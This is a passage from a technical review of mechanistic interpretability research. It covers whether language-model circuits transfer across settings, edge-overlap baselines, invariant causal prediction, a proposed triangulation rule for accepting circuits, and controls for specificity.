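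Two other results don't depend on that calculation. First, edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70M, so edges found in only one or two conditions are hardly needed. Second, edges found in only one condition are very unstable: when ACDC searched three datasets from the same band, 87–93% of these edges appeared in just one of the three circuits, whereas 57–82% of core edges appeared in all three. If the model needed particular edges for rare words, repeated searches on rare words should have kept finding them.

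A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained for a circuit's own band. It disappeared when the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with zeros, but zeroing left the larger models with almost no accuracy, so there was little to compare. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, although transfer efficiency in the 1.4B model fell to 66%. A slight real difference between bands is therefore still possible.

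The choice of search algorithm doesn't explain the main result. EAP-IG selected quite different edges from ACDC, with overlaps of 0.28–0.60, but its circuits' own-band advantage never exceeded 4.6 points. The researchers also repeated the core experiments on subject–verb agreement, using prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which should continue with "are". Across the three bands they could match for word length, transfer efficiency was 94–99%.

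### Swapping what the edges carry

Circuits with the same edges could still carry different information. To check, Makou and colleagues copied the residual vector at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, then recorded whether the model output the first prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time. The success rate for copying between bands was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for copying within a band.

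These swaps worked best late in the network, for instance around layer 21 of 24 in the 1.4B model. By then the model has probably done most of the computation needed to find the answer. The result is therefore good evidence that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that it finds the answer in the same way.

Word frequency did affect how early the models settled on a prediction. The logit lens, which converts the residual stream into a provisional prediction after every layer, showed that predictions settled 61–72% of the way through the network for common words and 78–90% for rare words. The extracted circuits had nearly the same timing as the full models. The models do process rare words somewhat differently, but the delay doesn't require a separate circuit.

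### Keeping a component or keeping an edge

Whether a circuit seems to transfer also depends on which connections the test leaves intact. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes two of those connections. In an edge-level test, only those two carry clean activations and the other 48 carry corrupted ones. In a source-level test, all 50 stay clean because the head belongs to the circuit, so the model can use 48 connections that the search excluded.

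In the 1.4B model, the universal core gets about 12% of prompts right in an edge-level test and about 97% in a source-level test, so the source-level test inflates the score by 85 points. In the 70M model, it inflates the score by 22 points. Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level tests for any comparison between settings and treat source-level scores as an upper bound.

A source-level test can also miss a real change. If a model connects the same heads differently in the two settings, each circuit will keep all the connections from those heads, and both will probably pass in both settings. Finding the same heads in both settings is therefore limited evidence that the mechanism is the same. For example, Nainani and colleagues found that on IOI prompts with extra repetitions of the names, the heads of the published circuit kept their original functions, but the circuit reproduced the full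 model's behaviour less well than on the original prompts. The name movers shifted their attention more in the full model than in the isolated circuit, which suggests that something outside the circuit was influencing them.

### A model trained to use two rules

Results like these would mean little if the method always found circuits to be interchangeable, so Makou and colleagues built a case where it should find that they are not. They trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy what followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the word in a fixed table memorised during training. Two prompts that differ only in their first token can therefore have different right answers.

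Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked that the rules relied on different parts of the model. In six of the seven, removing the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but spared the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. They then ran the same search and comparisons on these six models.

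| Comparison | Edge overlap | Transfer efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words of different frequency, five Pythia models | 0.37–0.76 | 81% to 97% |
| Two rules, six small models | 0.21 | −6% |

Two circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. The lower figure is not far above the 0.14 expected from the circuits' sizes alone, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist. But copying through attention and recalling through MLP blocks are about as different as two mechanisms in a transformer can be. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this control doesn't show whether they would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a large pretrained model.

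They state several other limits. They studied one family of models, two simple tasks and one kind of change. ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so it can't reveal that two bands use the same edge at different positions. The smallest own-band advantage that their copying experiments detected was 1.6 percentage points, and a weaker specialisation could have gone undetected. They claim only that a structural difference isn't enough to show specialisation, not that every such difference is a phantom.

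### When shared heads come from a tie-break

High overlap can be as misleading as low overlap. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten heads with the most selected edges. On proofs that both models solved, the two lists had an overlap of 0.67, but groups of similar edges had an overlap of only 0.16.

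The current version of Sheng and Fu's paper withdraws the claim in its July 2026 abstract that the set of selected heads is stable, so it no longer supports the idea that the heads stay the same while the edges between them vary. Many heads had exactly the same number of connections, and the code broke ties by the order in which it numbered the heads, so both lists filled up with the same heads from the start of that order. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap between the lists fell from 0.67 to 0.03. A separate scoring method, which produced no ties at the cutoff, gave an overlap of 0.006, about what chance would give for two lists of ten drawn from the model's 1,024 heads.

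Their other overlap figures also need a chance baseline. The 0.16 for groups of edges is close to the 0.155 they got by sampling groups at random according to the groups' scores. Repeated extraction from a single model gave overlaps of 0.78–0.80, but for the model with 75% of its weights at zero, random selections of the same size gave 0.75–0.77.

None of this establishes that the two models prove things differently. They were trained separately, so a head with a given number may do something different in each. In one pair of examples that Sheng and Fu examined closely, the two models used different components to carry out the same broad steps, from reading the premises to raising the logits of the right proof step. The study compares models on the same kind of prompt, so it offers no direct evidence about changes in wording or format. It does show how much a claim about shared circuits can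 depend on a choice as small as a tie-breaking rule.

### Why other changes broke the circuits

The transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found between versions of one task seem to contradict the frequency study. The table lists some of their results alongside that study and two cases from other studies.

| What changed | Edge overlap | Result of trying the circuits in each other's setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
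| Rare or common words, Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | Average accuracy fell by about 2 points |
| Bare sum or question in English, Llama | 0.35 | Almost no loss in either direction |
| Names or letters in IOI, Llama | 0.38 | Faithfulness fell by 0.11 and 0.14 |
| First or last object in a list, Qwen | 0.41 | The first object's circuit fell to 0.27 on the last, but the reverse swap worked |
| One pair of agreement templates, GPT-2 small | 0.13 | One circuit favoured the wrong verb on the other prompt |
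| IOI templates, GPT-2 small | Clusters by order of names | Franco and colleagues compared circuits without swapping them |

The first four overlaps are nearly the same, but the effects of the swaps range from harmless to severe. Comparisons between studies are rough because circuit sizes and search methods differ. But even among the three rows from Rai and colleagues, who used one method and one circuit size, the pair with the lowest overlap transferred best.

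What each study changed explains most of the conflict. Changing word frequency leaves the template, the positions and the kind of answer the same. Replacing names with letters changes the kind of word the model must predict. Asking about the last object in a list instead of the first changes where the answer is. The amount of surface change doesn't seem to matter. When Makou and colleagues removed all ten distracting words from the copying prompts, transfer efficiency was 96.7%, even though the circuits' overlap was only 0.54.

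The studies also use different criteria for transfer. Rai and colleagues counted any loss beyond the noise as a failure, while Makou and colleagues emphasised averages over all the bands, which hide a large asymmetry. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, while circuits found on the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rare ones. Under Rai and colleagues' stricter rule, some of these pairs might well have counted as transferring in only one direction, which was the most common outcome in their own study.

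Makou and colleagues attribute their asymmetry to circuit size. ACDC kept 3.2% of the edges for the rarest band and 2.5% for the most common, and the larger circuits contained most of the edges in the smaller ones. A one-way failure can therefore occur even when the model uses the same mechanism in both settings, if one search recovered more of it. Size can't explain the one-way failures that Rai and colleagues found, because all their circuits for a given model were the same size. But a search limited to a fixed number of edges can still choose a more useful set in one setting than in another.

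If each setting's circuit fails in the other setting, that is stronger evidence that the model works differently in them than if only one circuit fails. But in the seven pairs where Rai and colleagues found failures in both directions, most circuits still recovered more than half of the behaviour in the other setting. The model would therefore be better described as using a largely shared mechanism, with some parts specific to each setting, than as using two mechanisms.

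### The same head with different inputs

The claim that GPT-2 small uses distinct IOI circuits for the two orders of the names is based on traces of individual prompts. Franco and colleagues compared these traces by the overlap of their edges, where each edge also records the direction that carries the signal. They then examined what the signals contain and found that head 9.9, a name mover, copies the answer in both orders, but the signals that direct its attention differ markedly.

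When Mary comes second, as in "When John and Mary", four earlier heads mark the second name with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 responds to that signal. When Mary comes first, the signal would mark the wrong name, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated structure. This is the reverse of phantom specialization, because the same head takes part in what may be two different computations.

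Franco and colleagues showed that removing the traced signals changes where a head attends, but they didn't insert the signals from one name order into prompts with the other. They also regard the descriptions of the signals as only suggestive. The transfer results provide some of the missing evidence. The circuits that Rai and colleagues found in GPT-2 small transferred well from "John and Mary" prompts to "Mary and John" prompts, but not in the other direction. The model could have an additional route that works only when the answer is the second name, which would explain this pattern. This is still a conjecture, because the two studies used different methods.

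In Pythia-160M, the traces group by surface wording instead of name order. The evidence for distinct mechanisms is weaker here because the clusters are based mainly on overlap. They could reflect real differences or be phantoms like those in the frequency study.

### Telling a changed mechanism from a changed selection

An overlap of 0.37 between circuits from two settings is unremarkable if repeated searches within one setting give 0.39, but would be worth investigating if they gave 0.79. Even then, the low overlap wouldn't show whether the edges that differ perform different functions.

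If both circuits work in both settings, the differing edges are probably interchangeable, but the model could still work differently in each setting. A circuit may pass in both because it contains two mechanisms, as the mixed circuits for addition and boxes did. Or the model may send different information along the same edges. A faithfulness test lets through whatever an edge normally carries, so head 9.9 could receive one signal in the first setting and another in the second without lowering either score. Detecting this requires swapping the activations themselves at the point where the two explanations predict different information.

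A circuit that fails in the new setting may still contain most of the right mechanism. Hanna and colleagues' Greater-Than circuit, for example, needed only a few extra components to work well on lists of numbers, so the model had extended the mechanism for that format rather than replacing it. Adding the missing components one group at a time can distinguish this kind of failure from one where hardly any of the old circuit is useful.

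The most direct evidence comes from removing the components that only one setting's circuit contains and leaving the rest of the model intact. Sheng and Fu did this for proofs that combine two rules, such as proving "p and q, or r" from p and q. They removed the components that were in the circuit for the combined proof but not in the circuit for either single rule. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, accuracy on combined proofs fell from 97.5–100% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. So the model relies on these components for combined proofs but not for single rules, although in at least one task their contribution was small.

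If a removal harms one task more than another, the first task may simply be harder and so suffer more from any damage. This can't explain a result where two removals each harm a different task more, as when heads and then MLP blocks were removed from the models trained on two rules. The equivalent experiment for IOI would remove the edges found only with names and, separately, those found only with letters. If each removal harmed only the kind of prompt used to find its edges, the circuits would differ in function as well as in their edges. If each harmed both kinds about equally, the circuits would differ mostly in which edges the search had selected.

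## How can stability across settings serve as a test for accepting a circuit?

A circuit is less likely to depend on a surface cue if its effects stay the same when the wording or language changes. Statisticians use similar reasoning to look for causes in data from several environments. In December 2025 Long built on that reasoning to propose triangulation, a rule for deciding whether to accept a circuit as an explanation.

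### Invariant causal prediction

Suppose we have data from different places or periods and want to know which of several measured variables directly cause an outcome Y. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that, once we know the values of all of Y's direct causes, the distribution of Y stays the same even if something disturbs any variable other than Y. Predictions based on Y's effects, or on only some of its causes, may not be stable.

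For example, suppose X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2:

Y = X1 + noise, X2 = cY + noise.

X1 and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. Y then has variance 2, and the slope for predicting Y from X2 is 2c / (2c² + 1). If c is 1 in one environment and 2 in another, this slope falls from 2/3 to 4/9, while the slope for X1 stays at 1. X2 still predicts Y better in both environments, leaving a variance of 2/3 unexplained in the first and 2/9 in the second, compared with 1 for X1. A researcher who compared the variables only on how well they predict Y would therefore wrongly choose X2.

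Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the variables, including the empty one, and rejects a subset if its relationship to Y differs between environments. It reports only the variables that appear in every subset it did not reject. The table adds a third environment, in which c is 1 again but X1 has variance 4.

| Variables used to predict Y | c = 1, variance of X1 = 1 | c = 2, variance of X1 = 1 | c = 1, variance of X1 = 4 |
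| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 |
| X1 | Slope 1 | Slope 1 | Slope 1 |
| X2 | Slope 2/3 | Slope 4/9 | Slope 5/6 |
| X1 and X2 | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2 | Slopes 1/5 and 2/5 | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2 |

With only the first two environments, X1 survives, but the empty set also survives because changing c has no effect on Y. These two sets share no variables, so the method reports no causes. With the first and third environments, X1 alone and X1 with X2 survive, so the method reports X1. The environments therefore have to disturb the causes of Y, because disturbing an effect can only rule that effect out. With a single environment, the empty set always survives, so the method never reports any causes.

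If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the method is guaranteed to report a false cause at most 5% of the time. This is because the set of true causes survives with at least 95% probability, and when it does, no other variable can appear in every surviving subset. In simulations of 100 scenarios by Peters and colleagues, the method's error rate stayed within 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some scenarios. But the method often reports too few causes. It was best at finding the exact set of causes in 23 scenarios, while a competing method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

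The guarantee assumes that the environments do not intervene on Y or change how its causes produce it. It also assumes that the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the causes, which in the basic version rules out a hidden variable that affects both Y and its causes. If an assumption fails, the method will often reject every subset and report nothing, but it can also fail to reject a wrong subset. Mey and Castro (2024), in *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models*, let the slopes differ between environments but still need the noise to have the same distribution, which they consider arguably their strongest assumption.

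The original method also requires a lot of computation, because p variables have 2^p subsets, which is more than a million for twenty variables. For yeast data covering 6,170 genes, Peters and colleagues first narrowed the candidates for each gene to ten and then tested subsets of at most three. Martinet, Strzalkowski and Engelhardt (2022), in *Variance Minimization in the Wasserstein Space for Invariant Causal Prediction*, warn that narrowing the candidates this way can discard true causes. Their method needs only one test per variable, to check whether any stable prediction is possible without it.

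### Why a network is a different problem

In these statistical problems, researchers use environments as a substitute for experiments they can't run. In a network, a researcher can patch a head directly, and one setting is enough to show that the head affects the answer there. So the researcher needs stability across settings mainly to establish how widely that effect holds, and much less to establish that it exists.

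The statistical assumptions are also hard to carry over. A French prompt changes nearly every activation in the model and often changes the right answer to a different token, so we can't assume that switching environments leaves the mechanism that produces the outcome unchanged. The activations also have no noise, since the same prompt always produces the same ones.

An earlier abstract of the proposal, *Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, stayed closer to invariant causal prediction. It required stable intervention effects, and it also required the task score to have the same distribution across settings, given the circuit's internal states. Any proposed circuit that includes the residual vector at the last position after the last layer meets this second requirement trivially, because that vector determines every logit. Once we know the vector, the language of the prompt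 makes no further difference to the score. The December version instead tests the effects of intervening on the circuit.

Choosing components by stability alone, without intervening on them, can also pick out the wrong ones. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, gave four models examples of seven relations, such as antonyms, in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice. They used activation patching to rank attention heads by how much each contributed to the right answer. They also ranked them by how similar each head's outputs were for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. The two top-ten lists shared one head in one model and none in the other three.

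They then added each group's antonym activations to a prompt about "salty" that Llama 3.1 70B would otherwise have answered with the French translation. The heads chosen by patching raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points when the activations came from English examples. With activations from French examples, these heads mostly promoted the beginnings of French words, and with multiple-choice examples they promoted an opening bracket. The heads chosen for stability raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points with activations from English examples, 54 with French and 35 with multiple-choice.

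So the heads with the largest causal effects carried the relation mixed with the format, while the stable heads carried a cleaner version that the model seems to rely on less. An acceptance rule has to test causal effects and stability on the same components, because testing them on different sets of heads would hide this difference.

### Triangulation, step by step

Triangulation uses causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network follows a given algorithm. Geiger and colleagues used it to test an algorithm for how a network adds three numbers. They swapped the network's partial sums and checked whether its output matched the algorithm's prediction. The share of swaps that match, called interchange intervention accuracy, measures how well the algorithm describes the network.

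Long's algorithm has just one important variable, the meaning of the input. It predicts that the model's score depends on this meaning and not on the language or style that expresses it. The main example is translation into French, which often has to mark a person's gender where English doesn't. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Define what must stay fixed.** The predicate has two parts, the content of the sentence and the gender it calls for (masculine, feminine, inclusive or ambiguous). Changing "he" to "she" changes the predicate, so it doesn't create a new setting.
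2. **Build a reference family.** This is a set of inputs with the same predicate and different surface forms, here one sentence in English, German and Spanish. The output is always French, so the model chooses between the same French words in every setting.
3. **Find a circuit in each language.** The researcher runs an automatic search, such as EAP-IG, separately for each source language. Another search finds cue circuits, the components that identify the language or script.
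4. **Fit maps between languages.** Activations from a German sentence may not fit into an English run, so a learned map converts them first. The researcher fits it on pairs of sentences with the same predicate.
5. **Intervene and count the successes.** The researcher applies four kinds of test to each language's circuit and checks whether the score changes as predicted.

The score M compares French forms at the first word that requires a choice of gender. It is the log of the total probability of inclusive forms, such as the pronoun "iel", minus the log of the total for masculine or feminine forms, whichever is larger. Suppose inclusive forms have a probability of 2%, masculine forms 60% and feminine forms 10%. Then M = ln(0.02 / 0.60) = −3.4. If a patch changes these probabilities to 30%, 20% and 5%, M becomes ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.4, an increase of 3.8.

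| Test | Intervention | Condition for passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Ablate the circuit | M falls by at least τ_N |
| Sufficiency | Patch the circuit from an input with a different predicate | M moves in the predicted direction by at least τ_S |
| Stability | Patch the circuit from an input with the same predicate in another language | M changes by at most ε |
| Cue-only control | Patch a cue circuit | M changes by at most ε |

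"Sufficiency" here means that the circuit's activations can change the answer while the rest of the model keeps running, so passing the test doesn't show that the circuit could perform the task alone. Yao and colleagues used the same kind of test for their agreement circuit, partly because it is hard to define what lies outside a circuit when evaluating a single component.

The stability test most directly checks whether a circuit depends on surface cues. If a circuit carries the language of the input as well as the gender, replacing its English activations with Spanish ones may change the score even though the gender stays the same. A circuit passes the sufficiency test only if the score changes when the gender does. A circuit that passes both tests responds to meaning and is unaffected by at least one difference in form, the language of the input.

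Some of the formulas need correcting before use. The necessity test requires M to fall, but M is negative when a sentence calls for a masculine form. Ablating a genuine gender circuit would probably raise M towards zero in those sentences, so the circuit would fail the test. Multiplying the change by the expected sign, as the sufficiency test does, would fix this. M also can't reliably detect a swap from masculine to feminine, because it uses whichever total is larger.

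The cue-only control is ambiguous too. Long describes patching the cue circuit while holding the proposed circuit fixed, but the formula patches only the cue circuit. If "fixed" means frozen at its original activations, the cue can't act through the proposed circuit. A circuit that relies heavily on the cue could then pass because freezing it blocks the route the test should examine. Recomputing the proposed circuit's activations after the patch would avoid this.

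Long's paper describes plans to test the rule on several families of small multilingual models but reports no results. As of February 2026, its public record listed only the original version of 31 December 2025. The paper's claim that triangulation filters out spurious circuits is therefore a prediction, and the thresholds don't yet have values.

### From pass marks to a decision

Each intervention either passes or fails. The triangulation score is the probability of passing when a researcher draws interventions at random from a mix declared in advance, and the share that pass, k out of n, estimates it. To express the uncertainty, Long uses a Beta-Binomial model. If every value of the score is equally likely beforehand, its distribution after the tests is

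Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).

The rule accepts a circuit only if the score reaches a threshold η both overall and in the worst setting. The following invented example, with 100 interventions in each source language and a threshold of 0.8, shows why the worst-setting condition matters.

| Source language | Passes | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 95 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
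| German | 93 of 100 | 0.93 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Spanish | 71 of 100 | 0.71 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| All three | 259 of 300 | 0.863 | 0.82 to 0.90 |

The claim about all three languages fails the rule because the minimum is 0.71 and the whole Spanish interval is below the threshold. It fails even though the circuits pass comfortably on average and the lower end of the overall interval is above 0.8. The researcher could still make a claim about English and German, preferably after testing it on new data, since the first results suggested leaving out Spanish.

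A threshold on the minimum score becomes harder to pass as the number of settings grows. Suppose a circuit's true score is 0.85 in every language and the threshold is 0.8. With 100 interventions per language, the observed score will fall below the threshold about 7% of the time in any one language. With ten languages, a rule based on the observed minimum would reject this good circuit about half the time, because at least one score would fall below the threshold. The rule applies to the true scores, so a researcher also has to decide whether the estimate or the whole interval must clear the threshold. This choice matters less with more interventions per language.

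The interval also assumes that tests are independent, but several interventions on the same sentence tend to succeed or fail together. Long acknowledges this and suggests a model that groups them by sentence. The interval's guarantee also fails if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals for patching and interchange scores that remain valid however often someone checks. For a three-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, establishing that patching recovered at least 95% of the clean behaviour on average took 840 tests with the more efficient version.

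Asiaee also shows how much a score can depend on the mix of interventions. In one experiment, a simplified image classifier kept 256 of the original's 512 hidden units in one layer. It agreed with the original on 99% of tests that swapped each retained unit with probability 0.1, but on only 69% when that probability was 0.5. Both figures can be accurate because they measure agreement under different mixes of interventions. Better statistics can make either estimate more reliable, but Asiaee acknowledges that they can't show whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

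### How an average can hide a failed test

Long takes the minimum over settings but averages over the four kinds of test, and doesn't specify the weights of the tests. With equal weights, a circuit that always passes three kinds and never passes the fourth scores 0.75. Taking the minimum over languages doesn't help if the same kind fails in all of them. A threshold of 0.8 would reject this circuit, but it would accept one that always passed three kinds and passed the fourth only 20% of the time, since (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.8. If the fourth kind had a weight of 10%, a circuit that never passed it could still score 0.9.

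Averaging the test results hides which test the circuit failed, and this matters a lot because the failures can have different causes. If the circuit never passes stability, it may encode the language as well as the meaning, which is the fault triangulation should detect. If it never passes necessity, the model may simply have a backup for it.

A set of heads with no effect on the score also passes every stability test, because patching it never changes anything. If the cue circuit has little effect too, the set passes that control and gets 0.5 under the rule without meeting either requirement for being a cause. Long plans to set the threshold by running the rule on placebo circuits, which would account for such passes, but a single threshold still couldn't show which kind of test a circuit had failed.

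A simple remedy is to require a minimum score for every kind of test in every setting. Four kinds of test in three languages give twelve scores. By the simplest of Asiaee's formulas, estimating one score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 interventions, or about 8,900 for all twelve. Methods that take advantage of consistent results can need far fewer.

### Maps that create agreement

Triangulation tests what Long calls a mechanism class, which has a separate circuit for each language. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit from one version of a task failed on another, but that alone wouldn't count against a class with a separate circuit for each version. Much of the evidence that the circuits belong together then has to come from the maps between languages.

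*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment maps used in causal abstraction can take any form, every algorithm that solves a task can match every network that solves it, under a few conditions. These maps convert a layer's activations into new variables, let the researcher swap some of them, and convert the result back. The two main conditions are that each layer's activations still determine the input and that suitable activations at each layer can produce any output. The map can then recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and output activations that produce that answer, so the researcher attributes the map's computation to the network.

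They also showed that such maps can be learned. Their algorithm for IOI has one inner variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The algorithm outputs the name that occurred only once. They got 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights, using a flexible map built from a small neural network. These models can't do IOI, so the score can't reflect a mechanism they learned for it.

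The maps failed when the test prompts used names that hadn't appeared in training. Triangulation could have the same problem. Long requires separate data for fitting and testing the maps, but a map could still pass through memorisation if the test sentences reuse names or occupations from the fitting data. A stronger split would reserve some names, occupations and sentence patterns for testing only.

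Using only linear maps also helps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned IOI, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start. But Sutter and colleagues have no principled argument for preferring linear maps, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself. A linear map could also miss a mechanism that the model represents nonlinearly.

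Their criticism applies less directly to triangulation than to causal abstraction in general, because Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the swaps succeed, while Long would fit maps only to make matching activations similar. A map fitted in Long's way has less room to produce a false success. However, the stability test also uses pairs with the same meaning, so fitting the map comes close to training it for that test. And if a German circuit's activations contain the person's gender in any form, a flexible map could convert it into the activations an English circuit would normally have. The sufficiency test would then show that the German activations contain the gender, but not that the model uses it in the same way as in English. Only the tests within German could show that the model uses it at all.

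Long adds a limit, δ, on how far a converted activation may lie from the one it replaces. This should prevent some unnatural patches, but it measures distance from one activation rather than from the range the model normally produces. The limit could also reject a genuine circuit that represents masculine and inclusive gender very differently, because the sufficiency test is supposed to change the activation and that change could exceed δ.

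Even with a good map, triangulation tests whether circuits share a meaning, not whether they share a method. For example, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy under one rule and recall from memory under another. If we treated the two rules as settings and the answer as the predicate, a class with one circuit for each rule could well pass, because each circuit ends by carrying the answer. To show that the model also finds the answer in the same way under both rules, the researcher would have to add variables for the intermediate steps to the algorithm and swap those too.

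Feldhus and colleagues' experiments on grading text show how a result could depend on the map. In Qwen2.5-7B, moving shared activations from rating prompts into yes/no prompts usually changed the answer, but moving them the other way seldom did. If each format had to pass a sufficiency test based on the model's chosen answer, the rating format would fail and the rule would reject the class. With a learned map, the rule might accept it. That would be fairly good evidence that the formats share a judgement if the map were linear and worked on new texts and tasks, but weak evidence if the map were flexible and worked only on more texts of the same kind.

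### Reference families that mislead

A poor reference family can make the rule reject a good circuit. Take the English sentence "The student forgot their keys", which doesn't give the student's gender. A Spanish translator might write "El estudiante olvidó sus llaves", where the article "el" is masculine. The family treats the two sentences as equivalent, but the predicate has changed. Patching a genuine gender circuit from Spanish into English would correctly push the French translation towards the masculine, and the circuit would fail the stability test because of the Spanish translation.

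Long recommends several checks. A program can confirm that names and other entities match, and people can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Their agreement should reach at least 0.8 on the kappa scale, which corrects for chance. The researcher should also deliberately change the meaning of some sentences and confirm that the rule then rejects the circuit. Language models can judge meaning too, but one related to the model under study might make the same mistakes.

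These checks are less useful against the opposite problem, a family whose members all share the same cue. For example, an IOI family might have correctly translated prompts in English, French and Spanish, all with Mary first and John giving her something. The imagined head that copies the first name would pass the necessity and sufficiency tests in every language, just as it would in English alone. Patching it from a French prompt about Mary and John would change nothing, and the language cues would probably have no effect, so it would also pass the other two kinds of test. To expose this head, the family must also vary the order of the names.

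Invariant causal prediction has a similar problem when its environments are too alike, but it tends to find few or no causes, because many subsets of variables pass the test and these subsets share few or no variables. Triangulation doesn't compare the researcher's proposed circuit with alternatives that would also have passed, so it tends to accept that circuit when the environments are uninformative. Long acknowledges that several circuits may satisfy triangulation.

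## What controls does a cross-setting test need?

A circuit can pass its tests in every setting because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything. If removing a few MLP blocks ruins performance on IOI in English, French and Spanish, the model may be unable to work without those blocks. A cross-setting test therefore needs controls that detect such circuits, as well as checks for noise and for differences between the prompts.

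### Circuits that recur without being specific

Li and Subramani distinguish two properties of a circuit. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same components matter across a task's prompts, and specific if those components matter more for that task than for others. They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI, Boolean logic and multiple-choice questions, in five models of up to four billion parameters. They again defined each task's circuit as the components that ranked highly on at least half of the task's prompts.

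They first set the circuit's activations to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. Removing any large set of components does some damage, so they also removed a size-matched control, which was a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy.

Suppose a model normally gets 90% of prompts right, 75% without the control set and 30% without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is then (75 − 30) / 90 = 50%. The control set needs the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, because removing an MLP block can lower accuracy far more than removing a head. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, so a control set made mostly of heads would overstate the necessity of almost any circuit.

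An exact match isn't always possible, however. EAP-IG's circuits in the Gemma models consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of them. A circuit of 20 components could use 19 of those blocks, leaving only seven for a control that also needs 19.

For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than the control did. For each task, Li and Subramani then removed the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is removed. They measure consistency as reuse, the share of the components selected for a single prompt that also belong to the task's circuit.

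| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

So circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific, and neuron circuits were the reverse. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros raised the two small gaps only to 1.6 and 6.9 points. The IOI neurons were an exception to the neuron result, because removing them left IOI accuracy unchanged.

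The low specificity comes from components that the tasks share. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which sent most of its attention to the start-of-text marker on every task. Even when components belonged to only one of two tasks' circuits, removing them usually damaged other tasks as much as their own. Addition was the exception, as removing its exclusive components cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

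Rai and colleagues measured whether a circuit is enough for a task, whereas Li and Subramani measured whether the task needs it. Rai and colleagues' addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, which seems to contradict Li and Subramani's finding. Both results can hold because two tasks can need the same MLP blocks while each also needs parts that the other's circuit lacks.

Unrelated circuits can also score well above zero on their own. In Llama-3.1-8B, Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for completing repeated sequences had a faithfulness of 0.55 on addition, and one for the box task had 0.50 on IOI. If a circuit found on one wording of addition scored 0.55 on another wording, a researcher might well call it partial transfer.

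### Before searching for circuits

A researcher should first confirm that the model performs the task in every setting. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 85.0% of prompts like "Question: What is the sum of 20 and 40? Answer:" but only 19.6% of prompts like "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:". A circuit found on the first wording would have little correct behaviour to reproduce on the second. Rai and colleagues left addition out for this model, partly because its tokenizer splits the numbers.

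Accuracy also has to be well above guessing. In Li and Subramani's study, the models scored 57% to 88% on Boolean logic, where the answer is always true or false. Necessity was low on this task, and the weaker models had little accuracy above guessing to lose.

Good accuracy doesn't guarantee a usable faithfulness score, because the denominator, the gap between the intact and fully corrupted model's scores, can be tiny. In the setting where Rai and colleagues identified the boxes by colour, Qwen scored almost the same whether intact or fully corrupted. That setting's own circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.57, and a circuit from another setting had a score of 2.49. Resampling the test prompts could shift a faithfulness score by about 1.22, so they dropped the comparison.

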